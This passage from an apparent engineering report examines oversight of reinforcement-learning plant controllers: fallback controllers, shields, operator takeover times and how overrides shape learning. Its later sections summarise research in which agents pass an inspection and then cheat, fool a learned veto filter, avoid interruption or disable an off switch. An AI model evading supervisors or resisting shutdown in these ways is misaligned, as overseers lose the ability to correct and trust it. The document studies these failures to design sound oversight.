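*R* is a set of safe states within which the simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller whenever the proposed action would take the plant out of *R*. For a small robot vehicle whose simple controller brakes as hard as it can, *R* contains the states in which the braking distance, *v*²/2*a* for speed *v* and deceleration *a*, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so the monitor has to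 switch four times as far from the obstacle.

Heat behaves similarly. In a hypothetical hospital, chilled water normally leaves the plant at 7 °C and must not exceed 12 °C. The RL controller stops a chiller, and the water starts to warm by 0.3 °C a minute. The fallback rules would start a standby chiller, which takes three minutes to have an effect. The water warms by another 0.9 °C in that time, so the recoverable region ends at 11.1 °C. If the monitor takes a reading once a minute, it has to allow for a further 0.3 °C and switch at 10.8 °C, which is 1.2 °C below the limit.

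*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that there is no general switching rule, so engineers have to work one out for each plant.

### From the trigger to the return

In a heating or cooling plant, the monitor and the fallback controller belong between the policy and the equipment, usually in the PLC. The policy sends its setpoints to the PLC, which checks them and passes them on or replaces them. If the check ran inside the RL software, a crash could disable both the policy and the check. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always gets its computing time. A monitor that shares a processor with a neural network could fail the second requirement if it has to wait for processor time.

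The override shouldn't depend on a single sensor. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, and in the original version, pilots could not stop it by pulling back on the control column. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The pilots could have disabled it with a pair of switches, but first they had to work out what was happening.

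The most obvious trigger for the fallback is a reading outside its limits. The monitor should also trigger it when the controller proposes no action, or one that would take the system out of the recoverable region. Crashed software can't send a warning, so to detect a crash or a broken connection, the PLC checks for a signal from the RL controller at fixed intervals and switches to the fallback if one or two fail to arrive.

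The handover itself can cause damage if it makes a valve or a pump jump. Suppose the fallback is a loop that sets a valve to

$$u = K e + I$$

where *e* is the present temperature error and *I* the correction accumulated from past errors. The RL controller has left the valve 62% open, the water is 5 °C too cold, and *K* is 2% per degree. If the loop starts with an old value of *I*, say 20%, the valve slams from 62% to 30%. To avoid this, the software calculates the starting value backwards: *I* = 62 − 2 × 5 = 52%. The valve stays where it is and moves gradually from there. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer*.

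*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs with changing weights instead of switching between them. This works for some continuous settings, but a mixture of two safe actions isn't necessarily safe. If one controller sets boiler A to full power and the other sets boiler B to full power, an equal blend runs both at half power, which may be below the minimum at which either can burn steadily. A gradual handover also takes time, so it has to start earlier.

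In the classic design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the simple controller then stays in charge permanently. Later versions, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), hand control back once the system is safe and stable. The condition for handing it back has to require more than the trigger no longer being met. Suppose a heating plant switches from the RL controller to its old rules when its store drops to 45 °C. The old rules warm the store by 6 °C an hour, and the RL controller cools it by 6 °C an hour. If control returns as soon as the store is above 45 °C, the two controllers could alternate at almost every reading. Waiting until the store reaches 50 °C lets each controller run for 50 minutes at a time.

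That protects the machines, but the plant still swings back and forth all day because the policy keeps making the same mistake. Phan and colleagues suggest simulating the policy for some time ahead and returning control to it only if it wouldn't trigger another fallback. But the simulation may contain the same error that caused the fallback, so a plant could also limit automatic returns, for example to two a day, and leave any further return to a person.

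### Shielding

Whereas Simplex replaces the whole controller, a *shield* blocks individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the policy in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield in advance from a list of safety rules and a rough model of what the plant can do. The algorithm treats operation as a game against a plant that always makes the worst possible move, and permits only actions after which the controller can still avoid breaking a safety rule.

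Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it can add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

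An engineer could have found these two numbers by hand. The algorithm is more useful when rules interact in ways that are harder to see, and even this small example produced a game with 602 states.

A shield can sit in front of the policy and give it a list of permitted actions, as the action mask at Darmstadt does, or sit behind it and correct the actions it chooses. The second arrangement works with an already trained policy, without retraining. The shield then has to stay on permanently, because the policy may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

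The shield's guarantee holds only for plants that behave as the rough model allows, as Alshiekh and colleagues state. If a new pump delivered 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 7.5 litres and flood the floor, even though the shield worked as designed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the theory of shielding is well developed but that shields are still rarely used, even in RL research, and it offers software to make them easier to apply. The most recent power-grid test, in Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), was done entirely in simulation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its text still includes a reminder to insert the figures.

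Malik's shield simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would load a power line beyond 98% of its limit. According to the appendix, it then does nothing instead. In one test, a line failed on a small grid and each controller had to keep the grid running for up to 200 steps:

| | Steps survived | Peak line load (1 = limit) | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without a shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
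| RL with a shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level RL with a shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, but lines still carried 14% more than their limit on average at the peak. Malik calls the limits "hard invariants", which this result contradicts. This is probably because doing nothing isn't safe once a line is overloaded. In Simplex terms, the grid had already left the recoverable region of a fallback controller that does nothing. Malik also acknowledges that looking one step ahead misses overloads that build up slowly.

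The two-level controller, in which the policy proposes changes to the grid's layout, did much better and hardly needed its shield. But on a larger grid, the plain policy without a shield survived all 200 steps with a peak load of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. The results therefore support shielding after a line failure on a small grid, but not the study's broader conclusion that a controller needs both the two levels and the shield.

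### Data centres and commercial buildings

In the best-known industrial case, Google announced in August 2018 that its AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards low-confidence actions. It checks the rest in the cloud against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again on site. Software monitors the plant continuously and keeps the cloud and the site in constant contact. If the system violates a limit, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, with the conventional rules as a backup. Operators can take over at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

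Savings grew from 12% when automatic control began to about 30% nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives about 40% for the earlier system, which only made recommendations. Neither figure comes from a direct comparison of the two systems, so the difference doesn't show how much automation reduced savings. The 30% is relative to the data centres' own past performance, so it could include the effects of other changes made since then. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the operators or the automatic failover had to step in.

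*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed RL, because no public primary source establishes that it used RL. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, say their own RL algorithm is similar to it. The line between RL and model-predictive control is also blurred in other Google work. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes an RL agent that regulated a server floor. The system's safeguards would be worth copying whether or not it is called RL.

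The later trials give much better evidence. Luo and colleagues worked with the building-equipment company Trane at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Their RL controller, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plant on alternate days and Trane's rules ran it on the others. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the two hours after each handover. Over three months, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Engineers had improved the rules before the trials, so savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, and the trials didn't cover a full year.

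The rules controlled the building by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no valid action. Either Trane or the researchers could also turn BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uneasy. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. Hand-written rules set the number of running chillers, which has long-lasting effects.

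BCOOLER met most of its limits about as reliably as Trane's rules did, but its own filter was not an independent safeguard. Ten neural networks predicted 24 quantities, such as the water temperature, for each possible action. The filter kept an action only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread among the ten networks and *u* the limit. With a limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.2 passes if the spread is 0.5 and fails if it is 1. But networks trained on the same faulty data can agree with one another and all be wrong.

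In a similar case from the trials, sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned that it could set a chiller to 47 °F and still meet the 45 °F limit on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues consider this a useful correction. If the main pipe's sensor had been faulty, it would have been a mistake, and no limit based on that sensor could have revealed it. The building management system's separate checks on BCOOLER's actions are therefore essential, and a second sensor on the pipe would be even better.

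Later work is less thoroughly documented. The 2026 survey still describes the Trane work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The Merck cooling project and the Aramco gas plant described earlier suggest that industrial use is spreading, but neither yet has a published record of how often people or fallback rules took over.

### Takeover time

Suppliers often reassure a buyer that a person can override the controller at any time and so remains in control. Whether that is true depends on an inequality, which adds the operator's own time, step by step, to the equipment's lead time from the previous section:

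$$T_{\text{limit}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{effect}}$$

The left side is the time until the plant breaches a limit, and the last term on the right is the lead time.

In the same hospital without an automatic fallback, the chilled water takes nearly 17 minutes to warm from 7 °C to 12 °C. An alarm sounds at 9 °C, which leaves 10 minutes before the water reaches 12 °C. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 to understand what is wrong, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to start the standby chiller, which takes another 3 to have an effect. By the end of those 12 minutes, the water has reached 12.6 °C. An alarm at 8.4 °C would leave just enough time.

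But some operators take longer than average. If an operator needs 10 minutes to understand the problem instead of 5, the total is 17 minutes, in which the water warms by 5.1 °C. The alarm would have to sound at 6.9 °C, which is below the normal temperature. An alarm therefore can't protect the hospital when diagnosis is this slow, and the hospital needs the automatic fallback.

An easier improvement is to let the operator switch to the old rules first and look for the cause afterwards, which skips most of the diagnosis. With 1 minute each to notice, decide and act, and 3 for the chiller, she needs 6 minutes, and an alarm at 10.2 °C is early enough. This advantage is lost if managers demand a justification for every override. Switching also doesn't help if the controller isn't the cause, as when a chiller has broken down and the old rules have one fewer to use too.

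Even a prompt override can fail if no corrective action is available. In the Trane trials, chillers could turn on and off no more than once every two hours, to protect them from wear. If the hospital had a similar rule and no standby chiller, the operator could press the button in time but be unable to restart a chiller that had just stopped.

A person with an override controls a problem only if it develops more slowly than she can respond and a remedy is still available. Whoever set the limits and the fallback beforehand controls faster problems. A supplier who claims that a person is in control should be able to state how many minutes problems take to develop and how many minutes operators take to respond. The response time should be measured in drills, not taken from the fastest operator.

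### Operators who mostly watch

The time an operator needs also depends on how much practice she has had in the past few months. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. One of these is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, even though the operator now gets less practice. An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks the preparation Bainbridge described in manual plants, where operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

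Another of her ironies fits RL controllers particularly well. If a computer makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check whether each decision is right, only whether it seems acceptable. At Google, the AI learned to produce colder water than usual in winter, which surprised an experienced operator but saved energy. An operator who overrode every unusual decision would have prevented that saving.

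Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of a simulated expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had been doing the task themselves, an effect known as the *out-of-the-loop* problem. The loss was smaller when people had kept part of the decision. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed, especially once it chose actions instead of just analysing information. An RL controller that runs a plant directly also chooses actions, so it carries this greater risk. However, the experiments were mostly short laboratory tasks, and a heating plant gives people more time.

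Skill loss is more selective than one might expect from Bainbridge's argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, after a year of RL control they will still know how to start a boiler but may be slower to notice that one needs starting.

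Drills are the usual response, and these results suggest that they should cover noticing and understanding a fault, the skills that people lose. An exercise that begins with "the controller has failed, take over" leaves these out. Trainers should let a fault develop unannounced and time how long the crew takes to notice and understand it, which also supplies the figures for the inequality. A simulator can only reproduce faults that its builders thought of. At Darmstadt, the simulator would have trained people to expect much warmer water than the plant delivered.

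Bainbridge also suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. A plant with an RL controller can easily do a weaker version of this by returning to its old rules for a day, as the buildings in the Trane trials did every other day. Doing so one day in fourteen would lose a fourteenth of the savings, which is less than one percentage point if the savings are 9 to 13%, and would give the plant a regular comparison between the two controllers. But a day under the old rules only keeps people used to supervising those rules. To practise running the plant, they have to choose some of the setpoints themselves, and if they do so only on mild days, they won't be prepared for a cold snap.

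The remaining option is to give the plant a *safe automatic state* that it can reach and hold without help, so that safety does not depend on a fast takeover. Many aircraft autopilots instead disconnect when conditions become abnormal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The startled crew had full manual control but flew the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

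A cooling plant with spare capacity can start every available chiller and hold a conservative setpoint, wasting some electricity, while a person takes an hour to find the fault. This state is safe only as long as the plant keeps its spare capacity. If the hospital's owner sells the standby chiller after deciding that the RL controller has made it unnecessary, the plant loses its safe state.

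## What overrides teach a controller that keeps learning

Every override becomes training data if an RL controller keeps learning while it runs, or if engineers later retrain it on the plant's logs. The controller may then give up a good plan because people kept interrupting it, or learn to carry out a bad plan where nobody interrupts.

### Two ways to value an interrupted plan

A hypothetical heating plant has two possible plans for the afternoon. Under plan A, the controller switches the boiler off at 2 pm and lets the heat store supply the network until evening. Under plan B, the boiler runs at low power all afternoon. Plan A earns a reward of 10 if nobody intervenes, but on half of the days the operator sees the store emptying at 5 pm and fires the boiler, which reduces the reward to 2. Plan B earns 7, and nobody overrides it.

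A learner that averages the outcomes it observed, including those after overrides, values plan A at ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 and switches to plan B. If it instead values each plan as if no override would follow, it still values A at 10 and keeps choosing it.

A single term in the update rule separates these two learners. Q-learning, as described in the first section, moves its old estimate towards a target that contains the value of the best action in the next state. A related method called Sarsa instead uses the value of the action *a′* that the plant carried out there:

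$$y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

At 5 pm the next state is "store emptying", where the two possible actions are carrying on, with a value of 10, and firing the boiler, with a value of 2. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values plan A at 10, the value of the better action, even on days when the operator fired the boiler. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which is 10 on days without an override and 2 on days with one. The operator overrides on half the days, so Sarsa's average is 6.

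Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, so it learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data, which here includes the operator's interventions. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it learns the value of one policy from data that another produced.

Q-learning keeps plan A's value at 10 only if the log records what the operator did. If the software instead records the controller's command for 5 pm ("carry on"), carrying on appears to earn 2 on half of the days, its Q-value falls to 6, and Q-learning moves to plan B as well.

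Moving to B makes sense as long as the operator intervenes on half of the days, because plan A then earns only 6 on average and a learner that ignores overrides loses 1 a day by staying with it. But a learner that includes overridden days in its averages will favour any plan that avoids overrides, including bad ones. Suppose a third plan, C, earns 9 by emptying the store at 3 am, when nobody is watching the screen. The operator would object to C as much as to A. The averaging learner values C at 9, B at 7 and A at 6, so it chooses C. The learner that ignores overrides still prefers A, which the operator can see and stop.

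### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so outdoor work earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted the outdoor work more.

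Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the controller's own behaviour instead of an event in the world. With π for the policy that the controller is learning, the plant follows

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

*I(s)* is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button. π^INT is what the controller does when interrupted, such as turning on the boiler, and θ is the probability that it obeys the interruption.

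A policy is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. More exactly, for every choice of *I* and π^INT there has to be a schedule on which θ rises to 1 while

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(s_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big]=0$$

*V*^π is the return expected from following the learned policy from now on without interruptions, *V** is the return of the best possible policy, and *s_t* are the states the interrupted plant passes through. In other words, after any number of overrides, the controller should eventually act as if none would ever happen again.

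Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa lacks it. Their counterexample for Sarsa is a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The best plan is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 when interruptions succeed at least half the time. Another plan, which is never interrupted, is worth 1.8. Sarsa settles on this second plan and never returns to the state where it could be interrupted, so it stays 0.2 below the best uninterrupted value. *Safe Sarsa* fixes this with a small change: it calculates its target with an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the action the plant carried out.

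Like the proof for split Q-values described earlier, these proofs assume a table of Q-values, a suitably shrinking learning rate and that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, that rewards are bounded and that random exploration gradually stops. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so data from an override in one state can shift its estimates in others.

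The need to keep exploring forever conflicts with a reliable off switch. If the controller always obeys the button, and someone always presses it in a certain state, the controller never learns what its own action would have achieved there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the controller ignore the button sometimes. In one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring it after *n* visits to a state is *c*/√*n*. With *c* = 1, that is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A smaller *c* makes refusals rarer but slows learning. An emergency stop that works this way would be unacceptable in any plant. The conflict disappears in states where people intervene only some of the time, as in the heating example, because the controller can learn from its own action when they don't intervene.

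Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether methods that search for a policy directly, without Q-values, can have the property. They also did not cover scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 am every night. A plant owner wants the controller to prepare for those, for example by filling the heat store beforehand, rather than act as if no interruption will come.

### Which algorithms dodge the supervisor

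Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the way an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the equation it solves in the long run. They compared Q-learning, both forms of Sarsa and an *evolution strategy*, which tries many variants of a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward. Q-learning's protection doesn't come from being off-policy, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores overrides.

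In their main test, a program can do a task in a simulation or in reality. The reward function has a flaw, so cheating always pays 1 more than doing the job honestly:

| | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 |
| In reality | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the program chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs:

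| Algorithm | What it learned | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Choose reality, cheat everywhere, get caught | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Choose reality, work honestly in the simulation, cheat in reality | 3 |

The evolution strategy got the most reward by passing the inspection and then cheating. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are preferable despite their very low scores, because the supervisor can see that the reward is faulty. A buyer who compared the four algorithms by reward alone would choose the worst one. The test is a toy problem with three states, and a heating controller doesn't face this kind of inspection. But a plant sets up a similar selection if it approves new policies in a simulator and then uses total reward to choose which ones to keep.

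Ignoring interventions can also be a mistake. In another test, a program crosses a grid and may drink whisky on the way, which gives a small reward but makes later moves partly random. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa drank it because they valued future moves as if they would always be carried out as chosen. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. But in a test with an off switch, ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa left it alone.

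The problem in the whisky example can also occur in a heating plant. Suppose rapid switching makes a valve stick, so that it later stays shut when the controller commands it to open. If the log records what the valve did, Q-learning treats the sticking as it would an override and never learns to switch less often. Langlois and Everitt propose that the designer decide which changes count as interventions and which belong to the plant. The training data should contain the operator's action when there is an override, but the controller's command when a valve sticks, so that the sticking shows up as a bad result of that command. A log that stores both the command and the action taken, with the reason for any difference, lets engineers make this choice later.

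### A correction or a test

The logged data aren't enough to determine whether the controller should learn from an override. Suppose the operator fires the boiler at 5 pm because a school at the far end of the network gets cold, and the reward doesn't measure the school's temperature. The override is then a correction, and plan A is worse than its 10 suggests. But if the operator was testing the boiler or misread a gauge, the 10 is accurate. In either case, the log entry is "boiler on at 5 pm, reward 2". A controller that learns from overrides will abandon a good plan because of a test, but if it ignores them, the operator will have to make the same correction for the school every week for years.

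Deleting the overridden days from the training data doesn't solve this, because removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If operators step in mostly on cold days, the remaining data on plan A come mostly from mild weather, and the controller will overrate the plan for winter.

People can teach a controller in more explicit ways. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists scoring the controller's behaviour, advising an action, choosing between alternatives and giving demonstrations, and adds that an expert can forbid certain actions during training. An override combines several of these, because it rejects the controller's action and usually demonstrates another.

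*Imitation* uses the demonstration. The software stores each state in which a person took over and what they did, then trains the policy to do the same in that state. For the heating plant, this teaches the controller to fire the boiler when the store is emptying at 5 pm, but not that switching the boiler off at 2 pm was the mistake, because nobody intervened then.

A second approach trains a filter to imitate the person's vetoes, so that nobody has to watch all the time. William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2018. According to Langlois and Everitt, the RL program learned to produce inputs that the filter misclassified.

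Combining corrections with ordinary RL has worked well on robot arms. In HIL-SERL, a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a person takes over briefly whenever the arm goes wrong. The software stores the person's movements with earlier demonstrations and learns from all of them off-policy, with a reward for completing the task. The arms learned jobs such as inserting memory modules into a circuit board almost perfectly in 1 to 2.5 hours, with about twice the success rate of imitation alone.

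Luo's team also advises against long interventions that finish the job for the robot, because they make the software overestimate how good the preceding states were. This mistake could be worse at a heating plant. If the operator rescues a cold network by phoning a factory to ask it to use less heat, the log shows a near-empty store followed by a good evening. The controller can't make that request itself, so it should not learn from that evening that an empty store is harmless. The plant also has only one cold snap to learn from, whereas a robot arm can repeat a task hundreds of times in an afternoon.

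### Penalising every override

The simplest way to make a controller learn from overrides is to reduce its reward whenever one happens. In RLIF, Jianlan Luo and colleagues used interventions as the only reward signal, with −1 when a person stepped in and 0 otherwise. This is attractive because the person has to recognise trouble but doesn't have to know the best remedy. However, the method depends on people intervening for good reasons.

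Suppose the heating plant's engineers add a penalty *p* for each override, and that overrides happen on a share *q* of the days. A learner that averages over what happened then values plan A at

$$10(1-q) + (2-p)\,q = 10-(8+p)\,q$$

and prefers plan B as soon as *q* exceeds 3/(8 + *p*). Without a penalty, that takes overrides on more than 37.5% of days. With a penalty of 22, more than 10% is enough, so four routine tests of the boiler in a 30-day month would make the controller abandon its best plan.

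With Q-learning, the penalty may lower the value of the wrong action. If the log correctly records that the operator fired the boiler, and the software subtracts the penalty at that step, the Q-value of firing the boiler falls from 2 to −20. Plan A keeps its value of 10 because Q-learning calculates it from the better action at 5 pm, which is still to carry on. The controller learns only to avoid the operator's remedy. To discourage plan A, the engineers have to apply the penalty to the controller's own earlier decision.

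Even a correctly placed penalty rewards the absence of overrides, and a controller can avoid overrides while operating badly. Plan C, which empties the store at 3 am, never incurs the penalty, and neither does a policy that holds the store a fraction of a degree above the alarm limit. Managers who use the number of overrides as a performance indicator would see it fall to zero in both cases and might conclude that the controller had improved.

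Most plants should keep overrides out of the reward and have people decide what each one means. If operators keep firing the boiler because a school gets cold, the reward is misspecified, and engineers should add the school's temperature to it and retrain the controller. If operators overrode the controller to run a test, engineers should change nothing. Reviewing overrides this way is slower than learning from them automatically, but a plant with two a week has only about a hundred a year, which one person can read.

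### The off-switch game

Sarsa averages overrides in as if they were bad weather, and Q-learning learns as if they would never recur. A machine could also treat an override as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The argument rests on these premises:

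1. The person has preferences that a numerical utility can describe.
2. The machine's only aim is to maximise that utility.
3. The machine is uncertain whether its proposed action is good or bad for the person.
4. The person knows which it is, and switches the machine off exactly when the action is bad.
5. Waiting for the answer costs nothing.

If the action has utility *U* to the person and switching off has utility 0, acting at once has expected utility *E*[*U*]. Waiting for the person to decide has expected utility *E*[max(*U*, 0)], because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Under these premises, a machine that disabled its off switch would be working against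 its own aim.

Suppose a new night programme for the heating plant is worth +10 if it suits the customers and −20 if it doesn't, and the machine's estimate of the chance that it suits them is 70%. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for a person to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 higher, assuming the person approves the programme only if it suits the customers and rejecting it is worth 0.

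Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then relaxed the fourth premise, since people make mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the heating plant, suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether the programme is good or bad:

| Machine's confidence that the programme is good | Worth of acting | Worth of waiting for a perfect operator | Waiting is better if the operator errs less than |
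|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

A machine that is nearly certain about what people want has little to gain from asking and will bypass a fairly competent operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Making it artificially uncertain does not solve the problem, because it then gets less done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

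### Objections and replies

Uncertainty about a person's wishes may not make a machine follow instructions if the machine is wrong about how utility depends on those wishes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which programmers have introduced such an error. A safe path is worth 1, and a risky path is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. In one case in ten, a wrong sign makes the machine value the risky path at 2 or +54 instead. Both values are higher than those of the safe path and of shutting down, so no instruction changes what the faulty machine does. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which makes the arrangement worse than having no machine.

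Carey's machine became worth having, with an average value of 0.9, once it was hard-wired to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe path and press the button if the machine takes the other one. But the problem returned if the faulty machine could find a path where nobody could press the button. A large reward for shutting down made the machine shut down even when it was working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down failed if avoiding the button brought even a trivial advantage.

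Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that its theorem is still correct, since it assumes a machine with accurate beliefs, and that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrong models to future work. Carey answers that an off switch is meant for when the other assurances have failed. A switch that works only if the machine's beliefs are accurate would not work then. The same reasoning supports the separate, simple fallback controller described in the previous section.

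*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) disputes the argument that uncertainty leads a machine to defer. That argument resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that designers may want machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines sometimes prefer not to learn because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable for large problems, and a machine that allows for errors in its own updating can rationally decline information.

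Neth's other objection is that the machine may misunderstand the answer. In his example, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose utility to the user could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5. If the assistant confuses yes and no with probability *e*, the expected utility of asking falls to 40.5 − 41*e*, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking at once the better choice.

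A referee suggested to Neth that if machines with unusual decision rules are risky, people could choose not to build them. He replied that many people are cautious about risk and would want machines to reflect that. The example of the misheard answer works because the assistant is already 90% sure. The less certain machine in the first row of the table would tolerate far more noise. But a machine that learns about its users becomes more certain over time, so it has less reason to defer as it improves.

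*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the earlier assumption that the person has all the information the machine has, and finds that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off. Operators can also have less information than the machine in a control room, where a controller may read 36 sensors while the operator watches five. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent their off switch being pressed, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

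### Policies frozen before deployment

Many industrial controllers run a policy that engineers trained in a simulator and then froze. Overrides can't change such a policy, so it won't learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong likewise note that engineers can train a policy to convergence first and add the interruptions afterwards. But a frozen policy also learns nothing from corrections. In the heating plant, it will keep choosing plan A, and the operator will keep firing the boiler, until somebody changes the reward or the limits.

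The off-switch game has little bearing on these controllers because it concerns machines that form beliefs about people and can choose whether to leave a switch working. A frozen network that maps temperatures to setpoints forms no such beliefs and cannot disable a PLC. Carey's argument for a hard-wired override still applies, because a frozen policy can also have been trained on a faulty reward.

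Freezing the policy doesn't remove the effects of overrides that were part of its training. If the simulator included the automatic fallback, the policy may have learned to rely on it, for example by letting the store run down because the fallback always refilled it in time. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but not afterwards. Engineers can check for this by running the finished policy in the simulator with the fallback switched off and counting how often it breaks a limit.

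A policy may also be frozen only until the next update. Retzlaff and colleagues describe three options at deployment, which are continued learning, a fixed policy, and retraining when conditions change. If engineers retrain a controller every summer on the past year's logs, it learns from overrides once a year, so everything above about what to log, which algorithm to use and whether to penalise overrides applies to it. The owner should therefore ask the supplier whether the controller learns while it runs and what happens to the override log at the next update.

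## What laws and technical standards require

A supplier has to tell a plant owner how a controller learns from overrides, or who keeps its log, only if a law, permit or contract requires it. The main law on the subject is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its strictest duties cover *high-risk AI systems*, which include some but not all controllers of critical infrastructure. Authorities also publish non-binding guidance on how they interpret a law or what they advise. Technical standards from bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are also voluntary unless a law, permit or purchase contract refers to them.

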